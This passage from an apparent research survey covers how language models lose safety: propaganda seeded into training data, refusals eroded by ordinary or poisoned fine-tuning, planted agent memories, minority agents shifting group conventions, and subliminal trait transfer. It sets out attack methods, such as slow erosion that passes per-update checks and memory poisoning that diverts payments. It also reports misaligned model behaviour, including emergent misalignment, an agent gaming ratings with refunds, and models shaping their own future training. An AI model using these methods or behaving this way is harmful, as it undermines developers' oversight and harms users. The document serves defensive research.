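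NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. These answers do not show that training changed the models, because many chatbots search the web and can repeat a page they have just found. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of deliberate manipulation in a small study, and attributed most references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A data void also gives a publisher a high ν if a developer later trains on the same pages.

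*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for traces in training itself. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It then tested whether the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would complete known texts when given their openings.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
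|---|---|---|
| English Pravda pages | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most appeared after the model's training data ended |
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A news site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Web pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Mostly empty pages, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the text | No |
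| Press release from a Chinese state broadcaster | Readable text | Almost word for word |

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The evidence on the Pravda network shows that its pages are in an archive, but not that a developer selected them or that a model learned from them. The RT article did get into the model, but a base model that can finish an article from its opening may not repeat the claim when asked about it. The failure with Doppelgänger is also inconclusive, since a model can learn from a text without memorising it. DFRLab also writes that only a full retraining can remove harmful content from a model's weights, but the slow fading that Souly and colleagues measured suggests that further clean training can sometimes partly remove it.

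The evidence that models absorb text is stronger for text that its publishers wrote for human readers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines articles that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. Such articles matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, and up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed general web text.

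To test whether web seeding could work, Waight and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected if the training had no effect. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. When commercial models answered the same question in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. This is consistent with an effect of state-coordinated text in the training data but doesn't prove it, because the two languages differ in many other ways.

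Some developers now filter out this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a new language model, describes removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and says its authors know of no earlier model trained with such a filter. Blocking by source easily stops a known network, but not the same claims on other sites. *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders had checked for support of recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, partly because some were on mainstream sites. Language models were also tested on the text itself. The best reached an F1 score of 0.73, and smaller ones often mistook pages about a narrative for pages endorsing it.

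## How refusals and values move under repeated fine-tuning

A planted text mainly changes what a model says about its subject. Refusals are more fragile, because training can weaken them even when none of the data concern refusals or harmful requests. A developer's own updates can therefore make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, as an attacker would want.

Most researchers measure this with the attack success rate. They send a model a few hundred harmful requests, often with no attack beyond the request itself, and calculate the share of answers that a second model judges harmful.

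### How a model represents refusal

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look for refusal in this space, they average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is an arrow r, the refusal direction. They can then remove the part of any activation x that lies along it:

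x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it caused refusals, according to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026).

Later results suggest that a single direction is only part of the refusal mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that removing it eliminated 69% of refusals in Llama-3-8B but only 42% in Mistral-7B. After they trained Llama further on data that included refusals, it refused nearly every harmful test prompt. They then measured the direction again, and removing it eliminated only 6% of the refusals, so the model must have had another way to produce them.

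*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) instead describes refusal as a cone, the set of all combinations of several basic directions with weights of zero or more. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a search to find small sets of neurons that could produce refusals by themselves in three models that had not yet had safety training. Because the search selected neurons for this purpose, it could have assembled a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. But removing a set raised the attack success rate from between 33% and 48% to about 90%, far more than removing random neurons did. Separate searches of the same model found sets that all worked but shared only 26% of their neurons on average.

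Refusal is much harder to track than a detector's centre. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado put Mistral through three ordinary updates, with and without refusal examples mixed in. The refusal direction turned by about the same angle in both cases, but by the end attacks succeeded 70% of the time without the examples and 1% with them. The distance the direction has moved is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has become more or less safe.

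### Why unrelated training disturbs it

Unrelated training might leave refusals alone if it changed the weights at random. If refusals depend on d directions in a space of n weights, a random change puts on average only d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 100 directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million.

Training steps are not random, however. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can bend toward the sensitive directions even if it starts out avoiding them. After a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

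−t · g + (t²/2) · H · g

Fine-tuning can damage refusals even if the gradient g, the direction in which the training error rises fastest, starts with no component along the weight directions that refusals are sensitive to. The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and H · g can have a component along those directions. Movement along them then grows with t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

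The result applies only to early training, and one of its conditions involves a quantity that is impractical to compute for a large model. The main experiments did not test the fourth-power growth directly, but they did show that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When training adjusted all the weights, the overlap between an update and these directions mostly separated harmful training sets from harmless ones. This did not work with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

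Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, offer an explanation based on the model's internals. They estimated how strongly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B favoured starting the answer with a refusal or with compliance. After training on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. On this account, the model still recognises harmful requests, but training has disrupted the step that turns recognition into a refusal.

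The ease of repair supports this. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 2% in one version of the model and from 86% to 35% in another, without any retraining. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A developer who notices the damage can therefore fix it with little or no retraining, at least as measured by direct requests.

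Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from an ordinary instruction set. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when they used the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% when they used examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples often asked for very short answers, unlike the model's usual long ones, and training on them moved the model back toward its behaviour before safety training.

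An attacker could contribute data that contain nothing objectionable, and wouldn't need to select them carefully. When Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, attacks still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 76% for random examples.

### Losses after a single update

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to a summary in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025), training on as few as ten harmful examples removed the model's refusals entirely. Training on a few thousand examples from Alpaca and Dolly, standard instruction sets not meant to be harmful, reduced correct refusals by up to 30%.

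Newer models have the same weakness. The table gives the attack success rates that Guo, Chen and colleagues measured before and after training on Alpaca.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples took only about 25 updates. Training on Dolly had a similar effect, after which Llama answered 67% of the harmful test requests and Qwen answered 74%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After training on 10,000 additional refusal examples, Llama answered none of the harmful requests, but training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 60%.

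A general ability test would catch some of these failures but not others. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after the short training of all weights, a drop a developer would surely notice. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the score was still 65%, but the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) also found losses in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. It is less clear how common such losses are among published models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined 14 fine-tuned versions of two small models from the public site Hugging Face, but the selection favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe.

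The choice of safety test also affects the result. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, describe an audit of published models in which different tests gave different results even within one model family. They average refusal rates over seven tests and separately count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses every request would otherwise look perfectly safe.

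### Losses over several updates

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the most detailed evidence on sequences of fine-tuning updates. They used LoRA to train each model on 5,000 code examples, 5,000 German news summaries and 5,000 science questions, one set after another, in all six possible orders. After every update they sent the model 240 harmful requests. The results for Llama-3-8B, which started at 5.8%, were as follows.

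| Order of training | After first update | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

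Every Llama sequence ended with an attack success rate well above its starting point. The same was true for Mistral, whose average rose from 52% to 69%, and for Gemma-2-9B, which rose from 2% to 8.5%. Across Llama and Mistral, the first update always raised the rate, but of the 24 later updates, 14 raised it, 8 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. With 240 requests, changes of a few points may be due to chance. Six of the eight declines came after training on code.

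The effect of an update also depended on what came before it. Fine-tuning on science questions took Llama to only 10.4% when they came first, but sequences that ended with science questions finished at 48% on average. An attacker who tested data on a fresh copy of the model could badly misjudge its effect on a deployed model that had already been updated.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three successive updates, which allows a rough test of whether several small updates do more damage than one large one. The success rate of attacks on Mistral rose by 17.5 points over the three updates, and by 7 points when the model trained on 5,000 code examples at once. For Llama, it rose by 23 points with three updates and 25 with one. These were single runs, so they show at most that splitting the data does not reliably reduce the damage.

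A longer sequence of updates produced a steadier decline. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Over the five updates, the model's safety score, which averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The absolute scores are somewhat doubtful, because a starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74% on the truthfulness test even if the other two parts are perfect. Bach and colleagues' fine-tuned models, most of them newer and of similar size, scored between 38% and 50% on a version of that test.

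Users may welcome the early stages of such a decline. The original Llama-3-8B refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sounded alarming. After three ordinary updates, it refused 12% on average and was much better at the new tasks. A developer who relied on user ratings or an A/B test would probably see an improvement, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

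The idea of a safety basin suggests that refusals should hold for a while and then fail abruptly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved a model's weights away from their trained values and measured

f(α) = S(θ + α · d̂)

where θ stands for the original weights, d̂ for a direction of length 1, α for the distance moved along it, and S for the attack success rate. Near the original weights the model stayed safe. Farther out its safety collapsed, so a graph of f looks like a basin with a flat floor and steep sides. They found this shape with two ways of judging answers and two sets of harmful requests.

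Bach and colleagues infer that one large step can push a model out of the basin, while many small updates might leave it inside. This is true if the small updates point in different directions, but updates that all point the same way add up and carry the model to the edge as one large step would. A test of refusals gives little warning before the model gets there.

The basin is an incomplete guide to training, though, because its formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) uses random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move a model in a random direction. Training can also shrink the basin while the model still refuses nearly all harmful requests. Bach and colleagues measured the safety margin around Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over 100 directions. After training on the examples with middling gradients, the margin fell from 78.5 to 65.5, while the attack success rate rose by less than four points.

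Within a single training run, the model's internal changes seem fairly smooth. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, its activations moved steadily out of the refusal cone as the attack success rate rose. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction moves sharply at the start of fine-tuning, then more slowly as the training error shrinks.

The same process can make refusals fail gradually or suddenly. Suppose each harmful request has a margin, the amount by which the model favours refusing it, and every update lowers all the margins by 1. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the model loses a tenth of its original refusals with each update. If they all lie between 4 and 5, it keeps every refusal for four updates and loses them all in the fifth.

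The sequence experiments look more like the first case, with uneven steps and no common threshold. But they include only one measurement of each model per update, so they cannot show whether refusals fell suddenly during an update. The steep collapses come mostly from training all the weights or changing them artificially. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that losses with LoRA grew gradually with the amount of data, but they trained a separate model for each amount instead of updating one repeatedly.

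### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change a model's broader values. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of programming answers that contained security flaws and did not disclose them to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

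One explanation is that a model can fit such data most easily by adopting a general character, such as that of someone willing to harm the user, which then affects its other answers. Springer and colleagues consider their geometric account compatible with this. They trained two small models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, then sent them 520 harmful requests of other kinds. The answers were about as harmful as those of models trained on openly harmful examples. This test measures lost refusals more than changed values, for which there is much less evidence.

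These experiments used all the bad data in one training run, so they do not show whether small amounts spread over many rounds would have the same effect. If different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same character, an attacker could change the subject every round, and no single batch would have a suspicious theme. Keeping the share of bad data low might not prevent this. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a training set that was 80% clean produced more misalignment than the bad examples alone.

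The limited evidence suggests that damage from a fine-tuning attack can survive later ordinary training. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained models on 100 harmless examples chosen to weaken refusals, then on a normal dataset for a new task. The models remained largely willing to answer harmful requests after the second stage. This experiment used a single large dose followed by one round of ordinary training, so ordinary training might still cancel the small doses of a gradual attack. It also tested refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about values.

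### Accident, fast attack and slow attack

The evidence that refusals erode by accident is strong for open models with up to about nine billion parameters, when developers fine-tune them without any safety examples. It is much weaker for the largest commercial models, whose developers can mix safety data into every update and test each version before release. (Replay of this kind prevented most of the losses in the sequence experiments, though often at the cost of more refusals of harmless requests.)

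There is also strong evidence that an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested models with defences designed to resist this. In all 72 training runs on defended models, answers were more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a harmfulness score. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data. Some models also became less capable, which would make them less useful to the attacker.

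An attacker who can run the training has no need to be gradual. Going slowly makes sense for attackers who supply only part of the data and need each new version to pass the developer's tests. Alssum and colleagues found that adding harmful examples to ordinary training data made the loss of refusals worse, but a model whose attack success rate jumped from 6% to 75% would fail almost any release test.

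No published experiment appears to have tested whether an attacker can erode refusals slowly while passing a check on every update. If the check compares each version only with the one before, a developer who tolerates a fall of two percentage points per update would let the refusal rate drop from 94% to 54% in twenty updates.

The closest evidence comes from the protected version of the model that Guo, Wu and Yiu trained. Their method restricts how training can change the weights. After every update, it also compares the model's refusals with the original model's and adds safety training if they have fallen too far. The safety score still fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points with each update, and by 9.8 points over all five. However, nobody was trying to get past the check, and the score covered truthfulness and bias, which the check did not measure.

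A slow attacker would have an advantage here over the attacker of a centroid detector, because ordinary fine-tuning data often push refusals in the attacker's direction, whereas honest data pull a detector's centre back. The developer's safety examples are the main counter to this drift, and in one experiment ten of them were enough to repair the damage. The attacker would also have trouble planning a steady series of steps, because the effect of an update depends on the earlier ones, and a third of the later updates to Llama and Mistral made the models safer.

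A proper test would let a simulated attacker control a small share of the training data over ten or more updates and discard any version that failed the developer's checks. It would also need to run the same series of updates without the attacker, because refusals are likely to drift there too.

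## Drift through agents' memories and through other agents

An AI agent can stop refusing requests it used to refuse, even if nobody changes its model's weights. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, and agents that work in groups learn from one another's behaviour. In both cases, text the model reads can have much the same effect as training data.

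### Stored text as a training window

After a task, the agent or a separate program writes a summary of what happened to a memory store. When a new request x arrives, the agent searches the store for the most relevant entries, M(x), and puts them in the prompt along with the request. The unchanged model π then produces the response:

y = π([x; M(x)])

Language models readily imitate examples in their prompts, so a note that an action worked before can lead an agent to repeat it. The note can influence the agent until someone deletes it or better matches displace it from the search results. The memory store therefore has the same role as the training window in a continually updated model.

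An attacker's share of the entries an agent retrieves matters more than their share of the whole memory store. In experiments reported in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents retrieved three entries at each step. One planted entry in a store of 10,000 would be 0.01% of the store, but a third of the entries retrieved at any step where the search returned it.

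An agent's standard for accepting new memories can also shift, as it does for a detector that screens its own training data. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's normal behaviour adapts to poisoned entries until they look like legitimate ones, so a fixed threshold for rejecting unusual entries stops working. If many entries resemble a stored safety rule, a program that merges similar memories to save space may also merge or delete the rule, leaving the agent with no record of it.

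A long conversation can shift a model's answers too, because the model reads the earlier turns before each reply. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) calls this context short-term memory, which does not persist beyond the session. Starting a new conversation therefore undoes this drift, but not drift caused by entries in a long-term store.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

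Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve themselves in four ways. Nobody was attacking them.

| What changed | Length of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a model trained on coding tasks that it set itself | 200 training steps | The share of safe answers declined gradually |
| Memory: notes on how to solve programming problems | 3 rounds | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
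| Tools: agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it | 2 tasks | Unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of second tasks, averaged over eight models |
| Workflow: a search for the best sequence of steps | 20 rounds | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The memory agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and its notes came from ordinary software repairs. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, less than half as much as the refusal rate fell, so not every lost refusal led to a harmful result. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought the refusal rate back up to only 66.9%.

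Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A customer could have caused this deliberately with one refund request and one high rating. This was a single run with a small test, so it doesn't show how often one incident has such an effect.

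Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of harmless experience more systematically by keeping the weights of seven models fixed and filling their memory stores only with notes from harmless tasks. The attack success rate still rose for every model on all three safety tests. On one set of harmful web-browsing tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A longer prompt can itself make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browsing tasks was then 38%, compared with 51% when it had notes it had collected as it worked. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. The notes that had turned a safe response into an unsafe one were mostly instructions for getting something done. Notes from successful tasks record how to proceed, but rarely when to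 stop. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, although each one was harmless.

In agents that kept adding notes, the rate rose early and did not return to its starting level, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about refusing 50 harmful tasks largely prevented the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

These results resemble the loss of refusals under ordinary fine-tuning, and they suggest an attack that would be hard to detect. An attacker could give a shared agent many routine tasks to fill its store with harmless notes, which a gate that looked for harmful content would not reject. If the agent kept a separate store for each user, the attacker would mostly affect their own sessions.

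Even a few rewarded exceptions can weaken a habit that a model learned in training. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then gave the model up to five easy problems, which took less work without the tool, and kept the results in the prompt. On hard problems, one trained version used the tool 57% of the time before seeing any easy problems and 17% after seeing five, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. Because all the history was in one growing prompt, this is closer to drift within a conversation than to drift through long-term memory. Skipping a tool is also much less serious than answering a harmful request.

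### How long a planted memory lasts

An attacker who can get a false entry into the store may not need to be gradual. In *MemoryDojo*, by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), the simulated attacker could only add text once to something that a tool returned to the agent, such as an email, and could not touch the model, the memory system or any later task. Yang and colleagues ran the agent through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks with five memory systems and counted how often it did what the attacker wanted.

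When the attacker used a simple text, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted on 8% to 21% of later tasks of the same kind, depending on the memory system. After another model improved the text through repeated trials, the range was 9% to 46%. The rates were lowest with a memory system called Graphiti, which nearly always stored the text but often failed to retrieve it.

In the longest sequences, which mixed several kinds of task, the effect faded over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack still worked on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta supplies a core set of notes in every session, so a planted note in this set doesn't need to be retrieved by a search.

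An agent that acts on a planted note may write a new note about what it did. With the improved text, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included material from these later notes. If each poisoned entry led to more than one new poisoned entry, on average, before it dropped out of the search results, the poison could spread without further help from the attacker. The poison faded in four systems, which suggests that each entry usually led to fewer than one.

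Harmless conversations already in the store weakened the attack by competing with it. When there were about 50 of them, the attack worked on at most 5.3% of later tasks, and it never worked with Letta. But with Memora, the most vulnerable system, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and one success may be enough to divert a payment.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that store facts about their users. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read, and used it to try to make the assistant store a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of 200 cases in which the memory was meant to change the assistant's actions. In one set-up, the complete attack changed later conversations in 41%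 to 74% of tests, depending on the model, even though the document was no longer present.

A memory store is easier to repair than a model's weights, because people can read and delete its entries. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven methods for removing 30 hostile entries of five kinds from a store. The best method deleted everything from untrusted sources, which removed four of the five kinds. The fifth kind consisted of instructions embedded in true memories from trusted sources. No automatic method could remove these without destroying the true information, so a person would have to review them.

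When an agent gives a harmful response and it's unclear which memory entry is to blame, *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each stored entry contributed and removes the most suspicious ones. This substantially reduced attack success in its tests. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deletion can still be incomplete, because traces of an entry may remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores shared with other agents.

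### How a group of agents changes a convention

When agents learn from one another, an attacker can try to shift the group's norms through the behaviour of a few agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with the naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last few games, usually five, but is not told that it belongs to a group.

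In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten names settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. The researchers then started groups with everyone using the same one of two names, added a committed minority that always used the other, and looked for the smallest minority that could convert the whole group. That size depended on the model and on which name the group was using, because groups that started without any history settled on one of the two names more often.

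| Model | Group size | Minority needed to replace the favoured name | Minority needed to replace the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25% committed members, but Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. Testing single agents would not have predicted this, because an agent with no history chose the two names about equally often. The preference appeared only as agents reacted to one another's choices.

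A simple model shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose that a fraction c of the agents are committed to the new name, and that every other agent uses whichever name its partners chose in at least three of its last five games. If the new name makes up a share x of all choices, an ordinary agent uses it with probability

f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

The group can settle only where the share reproduces itself:

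x = c + (1 − c) · f(x)

With c = 10%, this happens at about 11%, so the minority converts almost nobody. With c = 16%, it happens at about 23%. Above roughly 16.5%, the equation has no solution short of complete adoption, and the new name takes over. A slightly larger minority can therefore have a far larger effect. (The calculation assumes a large group with no preference between the names. In a small one, chance could push the share past the threshold earlier.)

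Under Kloft and Laskov's bound, an attacker with a 17% share of the data can move the centre by only about a fifth of its radius, because honest data keep pulling it back. In the naming game, by contrast, ordinary agents follow the group, so once enough of them have switched, their choices help the attacker.

A name is a poor stand-in for a moral norm, though. An agent has no reason to prefer one name over the other except to match its partner, and it loses nothing by switching once others have. A model refuses to help with a crime because its developers trained it to, and that refusal doesn't depend in the same way on what other agents do. Ashery and colleagues leave norms about matters such as gender and race to future work. Their results are most relevant to rules for coordination, such as a shared format or a customary way to divide work. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and differ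 widely, so it is risky to assume any particular threshold for newer ones.

Han and colleagues trained agents not to collude, which is somewhat closer to a moral rule. In their game, eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. An agent should therefore expect to gain from colluding if it thinks the chance of success is above one half, and a successful first round is strong evidence that it is.

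When success required four colluders, one form of training reduced the collusion rate from 77% to 36%, but the rate rose again over the rounds. In one group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The trained rule affected how the agents behaved at the start, but the payoffs largely determined how the group behaved by the end. In the published example, colluding meant sharing information instead of keeping it, so the game does not show that agents would give up a rule against serious harm as easily.

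### Traits that pass through generated data

One model can also influence another by generating its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained another copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, the answer was often cats. Filtering the data by content can't stop this, because the data contain nothing about animals. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German and number lists relied on a similar effect.

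Transfer occurs only under narrow conditions. Cloud and colleagues found none when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that transfer in open models also depended on training with LoRA. It was strongest when the set of added weights was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The size that gave the strongest transfer varied with the preferred animal, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any size. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

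The transfer also depended on a familiar context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. In the best case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same prompt present, but in no more than 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel. This is convincing for the small open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

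A developer who trains each version of a model on text from the previous one would unintentionally meet the first condition, a shared base model. An outside attacker would need access to the same base model and a way to get its output into the training data. These experiments passed a trait on only once, so they don't show whether it would grow or fade over repeated updates.

According to the LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models also sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it will affect future checkpoints, which they in some cases describe as future versions of themselves. In principle, such reasoning could preserve bad goals as well as good ones. A model that acted on it would be shaping its own training data from inside the update loop, so a gate that screens outside contributors would not stop it.

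## Robust statistics as a defence

A few extreme points can move an average a long way and turn the directions that PCA finds. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the right answer when some of the data are bad. Such estimates strictly limit what an attacker with a small share of the data can do in one round of training, but they don't always stop small shifts from adding up over many rounds.

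### Breakdown points

The usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. The table shows how five estimates change when an attacker replaces one or two of the numbers 1 to 5 with 1,000. The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of the values and averages the rest. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread, as the standard deviation does, by taking the median distance of the values from their own median.

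| Estimate | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1000 | 1, 2, 3, 1000, 1000 | Breakdown point in a large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 202 | 401 | A single value |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3 | 335 | Just over 20% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 446 | 547 | A single value |
| MAD | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

No sensible estimator can have a breakdown point above 50%, because an attacker who controls more than half of the data can make the clean points look like the outliers.

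The median still moves a little when the attacker has a smaller share. Suppose that honest data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds points far to the right until they make up 5% of the total. Half of all points must lie below the median m, and all of those are honest, so

0.95 · Φ(m) = 0.5

where Φ(m) is the share of honest points below m. The solution is m = 0.066, so the attacker has moved the median by 0.066 standard deviations and cannot move it any further by choosing more extreme points. The mean has no such limit. If the attack points are at 1,000, it moves to 50.

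*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why some error is unavoidable. An attacker can add one set of points to data centred on 0, and a different set to data centred slightly to the right, so that the two mixtures are identical. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can do this for centres up to 0.132 apart. At that distance, any estimate must be off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases, so the median is already as good as possible here, and collecting more data doesn't help.

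An attacker who can also delete honest points can do more damage. Replacing the lowest 5% of the data with high values moves the median by 0.126, about twice as far as only adding points would. Most users of a chatbot or website can only add data.

A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. An attacker who adds points can move the median by 0.32 standard deviations when those points make up 20% of the data, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

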